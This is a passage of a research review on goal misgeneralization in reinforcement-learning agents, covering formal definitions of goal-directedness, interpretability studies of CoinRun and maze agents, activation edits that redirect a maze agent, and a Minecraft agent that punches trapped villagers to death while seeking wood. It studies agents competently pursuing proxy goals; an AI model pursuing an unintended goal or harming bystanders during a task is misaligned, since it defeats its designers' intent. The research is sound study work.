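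A single path may also not be enough to identify the goal. When a robust policy walks to the marked goal, the hypotheses "reach this square" and "reach the marked goal" predict the same moves. The observer needs several paths, with the marked goal in different places, to tell them apart. On a misgeneralizing path, the two hypotheses already predict different moves because the marked goal is not at g.

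### The choice of devices and goals

The four kinds of path came from explicit instructions rather than trained networks. The misgeneralizing paths run straight to one of the squares on the list of possible goals, so the test shows that the method gives the expected answer when the right hypothesis is available. It doesn't show that the CoinRun, Maze, or Keys and Chests agents meet the definition.

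The result for a real policy could depend on the choice of hypotheses. In their own grid, Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, each a coloured balloon. Their devices could take account of the cell ahead and the last move, which makes 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. They report these negative logarithms:

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
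| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (one goal per path) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |

The inefficient path still counts as goal-directed, because getting to that balloon at all is difficult. A short rule about turning predicts the wall-following path far better than any of the four goals does, although the path looks at first like a purposeful attempt to avoid walls.

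This could be a problem for CoinRun. Suppose a policy in the 20 by 20 grid moves right ten times through empty cells and stops at the wall. About a quarter of all device rules move right when the next cell is empty, so the device mixture gives this path a probability of about 0.12/4 = 0.03. The end square, as a possible goal, contributes only about 0.0003 to the agent mixture. The odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of a device, even though the policy reliably reaches the right-hand side.

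A CoinRun agent has to do more than this, since it must jump over saws and chasms and dodge moving enemies. If the allowed devices include "run right, and jump when there is an obstacle ahead", the device mixture may still predict its path better than any goal does. The best-known example of goal misgeneralization would then not meet the published definition. If devices can only be long tables of responses to individual screens, the agent mixture should predict better, because "reach the end of the level" is a much shorter description. Nobody has done this calculation for CoinRun, and the definition doesn't specify which devices to include.

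Keys and Chests raises a similar question to the path with two balloons. If an agent collects six keys in turn, assuming that it is pursuing a single square would predict its path badly. Koch and colleagues did not allow the agent to switch targets in their grid, where each path had only one. For Keys and Chests they would have to allow switching, or add goals such as "collect as many keys as possible" to the list.

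### Cheaper and graded versions

The method also takes much more computing time in larger games. Calculating p(τ | R) requires knowing the best moves for R, which means solving the game for every possible goal. In a small grid, this means finding shortest paths to about 400 squares. In CoinRun, each goal might need its own training run of about 30 hours, so 400 goals would take about 12,000 hours on a graphics processor. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. They add that some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit naturally into either category.

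In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) replace the sums with a trained classifier. They generate small random decision problems with 10 states and 4 actions, solve half of them for randomly chosen rewards, and give the other half random policies. The classifier learns to tell the two groups of policies apart. If it assigns probability P to a policy having come from the solved group, the policy's goal-directedness is the odds P / (1 − P), which are 9 to 1 when P = 0.9.

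Checking whether a policy stays in the same state forever helped the classifier, since random policies do this more often. Once trained, the classifier can score a new policy without solving the game for every goal. However, the score doesn't identify which goal the policy pursues, so researchers would still need another way to find the behavioural objective. They would also still have to choose a prior by deciding which rewards and random policies to generate.

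MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a graded score. It measures how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than random choice does, allowing for any level of competence. In one example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the cheese has an average log probability of

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

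A coin toss predicts each move with a log probability of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese, or always goes the other way, scores 0.69 because the position of the cheese predicts its move perfectly.

This score compares goals only with random choice, not with devices. An agent that reliably runs to the end of a CoinRun level should therefore score well for that goal, even if a few reflexes are enough to produce the behaviour. The score also applies only to the situations measured. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would both predict the agent's actions well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might distinguish true goals from spurious ones by testing which still predict behaviour when the situation changes, but they leave this to future work.

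### Three definitions, different verdicts

In their 2021 preprint, Koch and colleagues use a looser test with no formula. A system has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective is useful for predicting what it does. "Reach the end of the level" clearly passes for CoinRun, since it predicts that the agent will run past the coin. The test would be stricter if the description had to predict behaviour that wasn't used to choose it, as Brown and Young did with their held-out pairs of objects. Koch and colleagues don't say how useful a description has to be, or whether a mechanical rule that predicts equally well would count against the description.

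Armstrong and colleagues instead compare the trained policy with maximizers of the true reward R and of some other reward R′. This comparison doesn't depend on priors or on a list of devices. But R′ can be any reward function, so an agent that plays well in training and freezes in the test can wrongly count as a case of goal misgeneralization. If R′ gives a reward of 1 for whatever action the agent takes in each situation, the agent maximizes R′ everywhere, even when it freezes.

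Armstrong and colleagues say just before their definition that the agent must continue to act capably, but the formula omits this condition. The preprint explicitly excludes objectives that merely restate the policy. The published definition instead relies on the prior, which should give very little weight to a reward function tailored to one policy because it would be a single possibility among a vast number.

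The three definitions can therefore disagree about the same policy:

| Policy | 2021 preprint | Published paper | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs past the coin to the end | Yes | Depends on the devices allowed | Yes |
| Plays well in training, freezes in the test | No | No, if "stay still" is an allowed device | Yes, with a tailored R′ |
| Pursues a wrong goal with many detours | Yes, if the goal helps predict its path | Yes, if the agent mixture still predicts better | Only if a rough match is enough |
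| Already pursued the wrong goal in training and earned little | Unclear | Yes, by the wording of the two conditions | No |

The last case arises because both conditions in the published paper apply to the policy's behaviour in the test. Armstrong and colleagues also require the policy to behave in training almost as it should under the true reward. Their requirement better matches how researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization", since a policy that already failed in training hasn't generalized its goal wrongly. The requirement is harder to apply to Keys and Chests, where R′ must give some reward for chests as well as keys.

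Later definitions handle R′ in other ways. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training environment. It shows that if every capable agent for the intended goal is a possible result of training, then so is an agent that capably pursues the other goal in new environments. This makes capability an explicit requirement, but it rules out the frozen agent only if "freeze here" is not allowed as a goal.

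*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* fixes the proxy goal first, then defines a level as distinguishing, for a tolerance C, if at least one optimal policy for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Suppose the proxy goal is to reach the corner of a maze, two equally short routes lead there, and the cheese lies on one of them. Both routes are optimal for the proxy. The level counts as distinguishing because one route misses the cheese, but an agent with the wrong goal can still pass the test by taking the other.

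## Finding out which goal the CoinRun agent learned

An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level might be moving right, heading for the end wall, or going to where the coin used to be. In an ordinary test level, all three goals lead to the same spot because the agent can't get past the wall, so counting failures doesn't show which one it learned.

### A wall the agent could pass through

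Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by making the end wall permeable, so that the agent could continue into the space beyond it. The goals then call for different behaviour:

| Goal | Ordinary end wall | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Go to the coin | Go to the coin |
| Reach the coin's usual place | Stop just before the wall | Stop just before the wall, or come back to it |
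| Reach the wall | Stay at the wall | Stay at the wall, or come back to it |
| Move right | Push against the wall | Go through and keep going |

The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The 95% upper bound on its chance of stopping is therefore about 3%. The 2021 preprint, which lacked this test, described the learned goal as reaching the far right end of the level.

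The test does not rule out that the agent learned to approach walls. Such an agent might run through a wall by reflex, because pressing right was the correct response to a nearby wall in training. It would then have to turn round, which it had little reason to practise in levels where the coin was always ahead. Still, "move right" predicts what the agent did on both sides of the wall without these extra assumptions.

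### What the critic valued

The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, provides separate evidence about what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues wanted to know whether the actor, which chooses actions, was following a faulty critic, whether it was failing to follow a sound one, or whether both were faulty.

The researchers compared the critic's average value estimates for images (n = 950) from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end wall, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end than at the beginning or in the middle. A visible coin made no significant difference at any stage.

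In training levels, the critic is right to give higher estimates near the end, because the coin is there and the agent has few obstacles left to survive. When the coin is in the middle of a level instead, the estimate should be very high a few steps from the coin and low at the end, where there is no coin. But the critic gave high estimates at the end whether or not a coin was visible.

An earlier result was less clear. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco plotted the critic's estimate over a single test episode and thought it plausible, but not certain, that the estimate responded to the coin. It responded far more strongly when the agent was about to reach the wall. In the comments, adamShimi asked whether they had tried more than one episode. The later comparison covers many more images, but an average could still hide a small response to the coin, or one that occurs only in certain surroundings.

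In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. The coin had usually been there in training, so the peak could reflect either the wall or the coin's usual place. Langosco and colleagues describe the critic's proxy goal as moving to the wall.

### How the actor and critic can disagree

If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. But the critic influences the actor only during training, through the error δ.

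Suppose the critic estimates 9.9 just before the wall and 7 just beyond it. With γ = 0.999 and no reward, the step through the wall has an error of

δ = 0.999 × 7 − 9.9 ≈ −2.9

In training, an error like this would make the actor less likely to repeat the step, but in the test the drop in the estimate has no effect. The actor had also never received such a correction during training, because episodes ended at the coin and the agent never got past a wall.

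The critic also has to give different estimates for a picture from the start of a level and one from the end, and a wall is a good sign that the end is near. The actor has less need to distinguish the two pictures because it can choose "right" in both. This may be why a place works better as the critic's goal and a direction as the actor's, although Langosco and colleagues say only that the two have different inductive biases.

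They describe the actor as having learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic's estimates track the wall, which was a proxy for the coin in training. The actor learned from those estimates to move right, which was a proxy for reaching the wall as long as the wall was solid. Both proxies worked in training but failed when the level changed.

Langosco and colleagues note that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values, so correcting the critic might not correct the agent. The critic also predicts reward rather than choosing actions, so it is imprecise to call the wall its "goal". In training, images of the end wall were almost always followed by a reward, and the critic predicted this correctly.

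### How attribution maps work

Researchers can also ask which parts of a picture affect the critic's estimate. An attribution map answers this by giving each part a score. Koch and colleagues calculated, for each pixel,

attribution = ∂V / ∂x

where x is the pixel's value in one colour channel and V is the critic's estimate. The result shows how much V would change if the pixel changed slightly. They averaged it over the three colour channels, divided each map by its largest absolute value and blurred it to make it easier to read.

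In both training and test levels, the maps highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin, enemies and saws. A saw sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, which made the signs of the attributions hard to interpret, so Koch and colleagues considered only their size. They concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but that the coin might matter somewhat.

Dividing each map by its largest value makes it risky to compare maps. A coin can stand out in one picture because nothing else there affects the estimate much. Gradients can also miss an important feature. Suppose a feature of strength a contributes min(2a, 1) to the estimate. At a = 1 it contributes 1, but a small change in a makes no difference, so its gradient is 0.

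*Understanding RL Vision* applied a method called integrated gradients to a hidden layer. This method avoids this problem by averaging the gradient as the layer's activations rise from zero to their actual values. In the example, the slope is 2 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1 and the feature gets full credit. The attributions add up to the difference between the critic's actual estimate and its estimate with all of the layer's activations set to zero.

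Even this method cannot settle which of two things matters if they always appear together. The article gives an example in which the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also give all the credit to the wall. Separating the coin from the wall shows the difference:

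| Credit for coin and wall | Both visible | Coin only | Wall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The critic's average estimates look most like the last row. The training levels alone could not have shown this, because they all fall in the column with both objects visible.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020) argues more broadly that explanations based on such maps in RL are often subjective and impossible to refute. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game. Comparing the critic's estimates with and without a coin is one such test.

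### Maps that seemed to show a valued coin

The agent studied in *Understanding RL Vision* also ran past displaced coins, although the paper's maps had suggested that its network valued coins. One feature in the third of the network's five convolutional layers responded strongly to coins, and the attributions for them were usually positive. In one frame, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%.

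jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on the altered levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. There was also no longer a single feature for coins. Several features responded to pictures containing coins, some of them together with saws or coloured ground. The researchers called these results "somewhat inconclusive" and suggested that the network's way of detecting coins depended on their surroundings.

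Jacob Hilton, the original article's main author, raised several problems in the comments. One was the missing speed display. The coin feature also responded to this display when the agent was moving right at full speed, so its absence could have changed the feature's activity even if the coin had stayed at the end.

Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels for both steps of the method. The first step picks a few directions (combinations of the layer's channels) that account for most of the attribution, and the second measures how much each direction contributes to the estimate. If coins contributed less in the altered levels, their direction might not have been picked, and a weak contribution would have looked like none. Hilton suggested picking the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions on altered ones.

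This would still leave two explanations for a weaker contribution. The early layers might respond less to a displaced coin, which would be closer to a failure of perception. Or the later layers might give the same response less weight, which would mean that the network detects the coin but makes less use of it. Hilton thought both were probably happening.

The example pictures can also be misleading, because they show only what activates a feature most strongly. Coins may appear in nearly all of them even if the feature depends on coins only slightly. Hilton had seen this with a feature whose examples all contained saws, though it often responded to platforms without saws.

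Editing the network gives stronger evidence. When Hilton and colleagues removed the saw feature, the agent's failures because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, so the feature affected what the agent did. But when the saws were invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting saws. Hilton and colleagues also edited the network to ignore enemies moving left, but they did not do the same for coins. Removing the coin feature and testing the agent on displaced coins would show whether that feature influences its actions.

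### Could the agent be failing to see the coin?

The agent could have learned to pursue coins but to recognize them only beside an end wall. It would then run past a displaced coin and keep going right, where coins had always been in training. It might even go through a permeable wall to keep looking. In that case, the designers could say that it had the right goal but poor perception, like a person who wants coins but walks past one without noticing it.

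When Langosco and colleagues corrupted an agent's images by changing the contrast, they classified the resulting perceptual failure as a capability failure. If an agent cannot see a displaced coin, it is reasonable to ask why that should not also count as a capability failure.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, provide evidence about what the agent's network represents. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and another, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. They then trained a separate helper policy to decide at each step which of the two should act. The helper trained on levels with displaced coins, so it could learn when the first agent needed the expert.

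One helper received the raw picture. Another received only the first agent's internal representation of the picture. If that representation contained usable information about the coin, the second helper could also learn to call the expert when a coin appeared. The helpers asked for the expert at these rates:

| What the helper received | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 11.4% | 0% |
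| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the raw picture consistently called the expert when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The other helper tended to call the expert near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Many of the displaced coins lay on ledges, so this worked well without any information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin.

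The agent's uncertainty about what to do supports the same conclusion. It was usually greatest at the end wall and rarely rose when the agent came across a coin in the middle of a level.

But the evidence from the helpers is indirect. With either helper, the agents did better than the expert alone, so finding a faint trace of the coin may not have improved the helper that relied on ledges by much. A lower rate of calls when a coin was present also doesn't show that the coin had no effect, since ledges and coins may appear in different parts of a level. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to locate the coin from the activations in each layer of the agent's network.

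Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, later compared such helpers in 19 environments. In 15 of them, helpers whose input included the raw observation did better than those that used only the agent's hidden features or action probabilities. CoinRun was one of the 19, but its test levels differed in difficulty, not in the position of the coin. An agent's internal features are therefore often a poor guide to when it needs help, even when no coin has moved. For the question about the coin, when the helpers in the 2024 study called the expert matters more than how well they performed.

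### Weak signs that the coin matters

Other results suggest that these agents detect the coin to some extent. The agent trained with fixed coins did slightly better than the invisible-coin baseline, although deaths may explain the gap. Some attribution maps highlighted coins, and Hilton's network had a coin feature.

These signs don't necessarily contradict Trinh and colleagues, who describe the agent's internal representation as coming from its penultimate layer. Hilton's coin feature was in a much earlier layer. A network can detect a coin in an early layer and discard the information before it chooses an action. The two teams also studied different networks.

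The networks may also have learned to recognize a coin and a wall together. In *Understanding RL Vision*, coins never appeared in the left half of the pictures, and the shape that the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall. A detector for this combination would respond strongly in training and weakly, if at all, to a coin on a ledge.

Brown and Young offer a possible reason why a network would learn so little about the coin. They compare some of their maze results with gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. In CoinRun, a long wall covers far more of the picture than a coin does. Once the critic can predict the reward from the wall, its errors become too small to drive much learning about the coin. No one has tested this explanation in CoinRun.

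It would also qualify Trinh and colleagues' view that PPO fails to capture things that aren't immediately relevant to reward. The coin was immediately relevant, since touching it produced the reward, but it was redundant because the wall also predicted the reward.

### What this means for the label

If the network never represented the coin as a separate object, the agent had no coin goal to weigh against moving right. Its behaviour would still be goal misgeneralization, because it competently keeps moving right and earns little reward. This also differs from the case with altered contrast, where corrupted pictures made the agent lose skill it had shown in training. In CoinRun, the agent kept its skill but lacked an ability that training had never required.

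If the network detects the displaced coin but the actor makes little use of it, the label "goal misgeneralization" fits more easily, because the agent does something else even though the information is available.

The label "goal misgeneralization" fits worst if the agent pursues coins but recognizes them only beside a wall. Its goal would be correct, but it would fail to recognize the coin elsewhere. The published definition could still count this as goal misgeneralization, because it compares the agent's path with that of an agent that knows where the coin is, and a coin-seeker that overlooks the coin would look like an agent with another goal.

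The critic's results count against this last possibility. If the network valued coins and recognized them beside walls, the critic's estimates should have fallen when the wall at the end of the level had no coin beside it, but they stayed high. However, the actor and critic responded differently to the wall, so the critic's estimates can't settle which goal the actor pursues.

To test the actor directly, researchers could put a coin beside a copy of the end wall on a side path. The coin would have its familiar surroundings, but the agent would have to take a detour to reach it. Running the same level without the coin would show whether the wall alone attracts the agent. If the agent took the detour only when the coin was there, poor recognition of the coin in unfamiliar surroundings would explain much of the original result. If it ignored the side path in both cases, "move right" would remain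 the better description of its goal.

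## Looking inside the maze agent, and a Minecraft case

It is still unclear whether the CoinRun network registers a displaced coin. The evidence is better for one of the Maze agents. Researchers found activity in its network that tracks the cheese's position, and when they changed that activity, the agent changed course.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese on a random free square in a block at the top right of the maze. The blocks ranged from 1×1, the corner itself, to 15×15. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the network trained with the 5×5 block.

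### How often the agent went to the cheese

When the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the agent's route doesn't show whether its goal is the cheese or the corner. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese inside the 5×5 block, which left 5,239.

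The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. It is wrong to say that this network ignores the cheese.

Three distances made the guesses better:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

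The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was long. A logistic regression on all three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes held back for testing, which removes a little over a third of the errors. It gives the chance of reaching the cheese as

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

where a, b and c are the distances in the order listed. The size of the numbers suggests that each distance is in standard deviations from its average. If so, the agent has a 79% chance of reaching the cheese when all three distances are average, but only 49% when the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the exact coefficients and put more trust in their signs. The distance to the corner does most of the work, though. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others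 costs less than one point.

Turner, Mini and Grietzer (2023) give two mazes as an example in a forum post with the same title as the paper. The agent makes a four-square detour to pick up the cheese in one maze, but doesn't make a two-square detour in the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner.

The 71.4% is also an average over mazes of many sizes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a forum post on the same network, describes a harder test with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found it in 40% of 15×15 mazes and very rarely in 25×25 mazes. Someone who watched only large mazes with distant cheese could easily conclude that the agent ignores cheese.

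### Why the fixed-corner result can still be right

The agent that ignored the cheese in the original experiment had trained with the cheese always in the corner, so going to the corner earned it full reward. With a 5×5 block, going to the corner is not enough. The maze generator leaves about 15 of the block's 25 squares free, so an agent that stopped in the corner would often miss the cheese. A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues also points out that "go to the top right" does not maximize reward in this training, because the agent still has to find the cheese once it gets there.

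The other networks fit this explanation. Those trained with a 1×1 or 2×2 block did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5×5 region. In a 2×2 block the cheese is either in the corner or right beside it, so heading for the corner is nearly always enough. The networks trained with larger blocks did pursue distant cheese in some mazes. There was only one network for each size, so the block size at which this begins might differ with another training seed.

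### Channels and activations

Each filter in a convolutional network produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Each number, called an activation, records how strongly the filter responded at one place in the picture. Later layers apply new filters to these grids.

The maze network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each grid covers the whole picture, so an activation near its top left mostly reflects what is near the top left of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere.

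These channels responded to the cheese even in parts of the maze where it had never been during training. So when the agent sometimes passes the cheese by, it is probably not because it can't detect the cheese there.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained simple classifiers on the activations of a different maze network. At most layers, the classifiers could distinguish mazes with cheese at a certain square from mazes without cheese about 99% of the time. The activations therefore contain this information, but researchers have to change them to find out whether the agent uses it.

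### Swapping activations between mazes

Suppose the 11 channels affect the agent only by carrying the position of the cheese. Then replacing their activations with those from another maze should not change the agent's behavior if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. If the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the agent should act as if its own cheese had moved there.

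Mini and colleagues tried both kinds of swap in 200 mazes and checked whether the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed. They also measured the average change in action probabilities over all squares in 30 mazes, and repeated this with 11 randomly chosen other channels:

| | Cheese in the same place | Cheese at another or random place |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese channels: preferred action changed | 11% | 40% |
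| Cheese channels: average change in probabilities | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Other channels: average change in probabilities | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's position and that the agent uses it. But the 11% shows that they also carry something else, since nothing should have changed in that column.

The averages are less impressive, and Mini and colleagues call them somewhat weaker than expected. An average over all squares probably understates the effect, because most corridors have only one sensible way to go. The comparison with other channels is still useful, because the position of the cheese made almost no difference for those.

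When the borrowed activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to where that cheese had been. When they came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent usually went to the corner instead, as it often does when real cheese is that far away.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

In a simpler intervention, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often walked past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit did not work for every square, and it worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top right corner.

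To measure this, they removed the cheese, calculated the probability of each correct move on the way to a target, and took the geometric mean. This is the constant probability per step that would give the same probability for the whole path. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after a few wrong moves.

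Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also register the cheese outside the 11 channels.

A third intervention changed the whole layer. The researchers recorded the layer's activations with the agent at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. They subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese and called the result the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the layer's activations at every step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

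Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and it worked in another maze only when the cheese there was within about two squares of the same position. Subtracting it therefore seems to stop the network from detecting cheese in one place, rather than making the agent ignore cheese in general.

The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing two versions of a maze, one of which had a path to the extreme top right. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, so the agent's attractions to the corner and the cheese are at least partly separate.

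### Several goals or many local responses

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails. In their forum post, they add that "get cheese" and "go to the top right" don't cover everything the agent does, since in some mazes it goes to neither place.

A competing interpretation is that the network has many small responses to features of the maze, each favouring some move, rather than goals in this sense. Together, these responses usually lead the agent to the cheese or the corner.

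The redirection experiments favour the first reading. The edited activation marks a place, and the rest of the network turns it into a route that may lead up, left and down in turn. A set of fixed habits would probably not produce a sensible route to a place a researcher picked. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also report evidence against the simplest kind of habit. A maze network from the 2022 project tended to move up when there was no cheese, but in a maze where the way to the corner led left, it chose left with a probability of 96%. A plain preference for "up" would have produced the opposite, though this was a single maze.

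The limits of redirection favour the second reading, since an agent that could pursue any marked place should reach the bottom right about as well as the top. The effect of straight-line distance also supports this reading. If an agent is pursuing the cheese and can see the whole maze, only the number of steps should affect its choice. This evidence is weak, however, because among the 13 networks that pursued distant cheese, the effect of straight-line distance from the decision square was absent in three and reversed in one, while more steps always made the agent less likely to reach the cheese.

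The forum post on localizing the failure gives the most detailed evidence for local responses. In the last convolutional layer, its author found channels that each correspond to a direction. High activity in channel 73 goes with moving right, and high activity in channel 121 with moving up. The author looked at decision squares where channel 73 was very active:

| | Cheese in the 5×5 block | Cheese elsewhere |
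|---|---|---|
| The way to the cheese was right | 98% | 33% |
| The agent went right | 98% | 98% |

The agent responded to the channel in the same way whether the cheese was inside or outside the block, but when the cheese was outside, the channel usually pointed to the corner. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares were closer to the cheese when it was inside the block.

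The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The agent found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. So the channel affects the agent's behavior, and in these mazes its effect was mostly harmful.

Channels for directions near the output don't rule out goals. They would be expected in any network that navigates, since it must eventually turn its target into a move. Deciding whether this network has goals requires knowing whether it settles on a target earlier and then works out the direction, or whether the cheese and the corner each add to the pull in various directions until the last layers sum them. The author proposes the second account but did not test it against the first.

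The two readings also overlap. A commenter on the same post observed that its account is essentially shard theory, which had guided Turner and colleagues. According to shard theory, training produces several motivations, each active in certain situations, and the agent's decisions combine them. If a "goal" can be a computation that steers the agent towards cheese when cheese is near, then a strong enough set of local responses is a goal.

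A reader of the first post raised a similar question about channel 55, asking why it should count as part of a motivation when it might only encode where the cheese is. Another commenter replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the whole chain of computation that draws the agent to a target, provided that the target follows the cheese. On this usage, changing the network's information about the cheese also changes its motivation, but such a change does not show that the network stores a goal separately from its information about the maze.

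The localization post offers a guess at how the agent acquired both tendencies. The agent may have learned to go to the corner before it learned to seek the cheese, and once it succeeded on every training maze, further training would not have removed the older tendency. This is plausible because Brown and Young found that goals from an earlier stage of training can persist in other maze agents, but nobody has checked it by examining this network at different points in training.

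### A Minecraft agent that attacked villagers

VPT, an agent that OpenAI released publicly, plays Minecraft, a more complex game in which players gather materials and make tools in a generated three-dimensional landscape. Its network has 250 million parameters, about 70 times as many as the maze network. It first learned to imitate people from 70,000 hours of video and was then trained with RL to obtain a diamond pickaxe. The agent usually begins by walking to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

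In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) suspected that VPT recognized trees partly by their surroundings. They looked for villagers, the game's peaceful inhabitants, standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers but stopped when they ran off. The researchers then used invisible blocks to hold a villager in brown clothes in place under leaves and logs. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

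The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and the agent did keep its skills. In one recording, it ran to the villager, punched it for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs overhead.

Jucys and colleagues studied only one trained agent and compared themselves to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat. *MultiSTEVE-1s* (ICML 2026) addresses this by studying 140 copies of VPT, each fine-tuned (trained further) to follow instructions using a procedure from *STEVE-1* (2023). The training settings were the same for every copy, and only the randomness in training varied.

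The resulting agents were similarly capable at familiar tasks but treated villagers very differently. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. These figures describe two contrasting agents, so a typical pair may differ less. Still, the original 30% comes from one network and can't be generalized to all agents trained this way.

Some training runs differed only in the least significant bit of a single starting weight, about the smallest change a computer can make to a number. The resulting agents behaved almost as differently from each other as agents whose starting weights and data order were all random. In the small mazes, the seed could also determine which object an agent pursued. Because all 140 versions of the Minecraft agent started from the same VPT network, their differences must have arisen during the additional training.

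### Wrong goal or mistaken object

Jucys and colleagues themselves say that VPT "mistakes" the villager for a tree. If so, its goal may have been correct. It needs wood to make a pickaxe, and it was trying to get wood from something it had mistaken for a trunk. The same objection applies to the CoinRun agent, which might simply fail to recognize coins away from a wall, but it is stronger here. VPT stopped pursuing villagers who ran away, so it was probably not targeting villagers as such, and it went on to chop real logs.

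*STEVE-1* describes a mistake that is easier to attribute to the agent's goal. When given a video of someone punching a cow as its instruction, the agent sometimes ran to the nearest animal of another kind and punched that instead. It may have mistaken the animal for a cow, or it may have interpreted the instruction as "punch an animal".

One result suggests that VPT distinguished the villager from an ordinary tree. In front of a real tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. When Jucys and colleagues let it attack only when this probability was at least 99%, it left the villager alone but still chopped a tree. This was a preliminary trial, and the difference could reflect either uncertainty about what the object was or a weaker tendency to attack it.

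The agent could also have learned to attack anything brown and upright under leaves, which in training would nearly always have been a tree. This test can't separate that proxy goal from mistaking the villager for a trunk, because the agent would punch the villager in both cases. A better test would give the agent a choice between the villager and a real tree at the same distance, and vary the leaves and the villager's clothes separately. Recording the network's activations during the test would show whether it distinguishes the villager from the tree even when the agent attacks the villager.

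## Changing training or deployment so that the agent pursues the intended object

Designers can try to fix an agent without first determining whether it has the wrong goal or fails to recognize the right object. They can train it on levels where the intended and unintended behaviours earn different rewards, or they can leave its training mostly unchanged and help it in the new levels. Both approaches require them to know or supply something in advance.

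### Random coins in a few training levels

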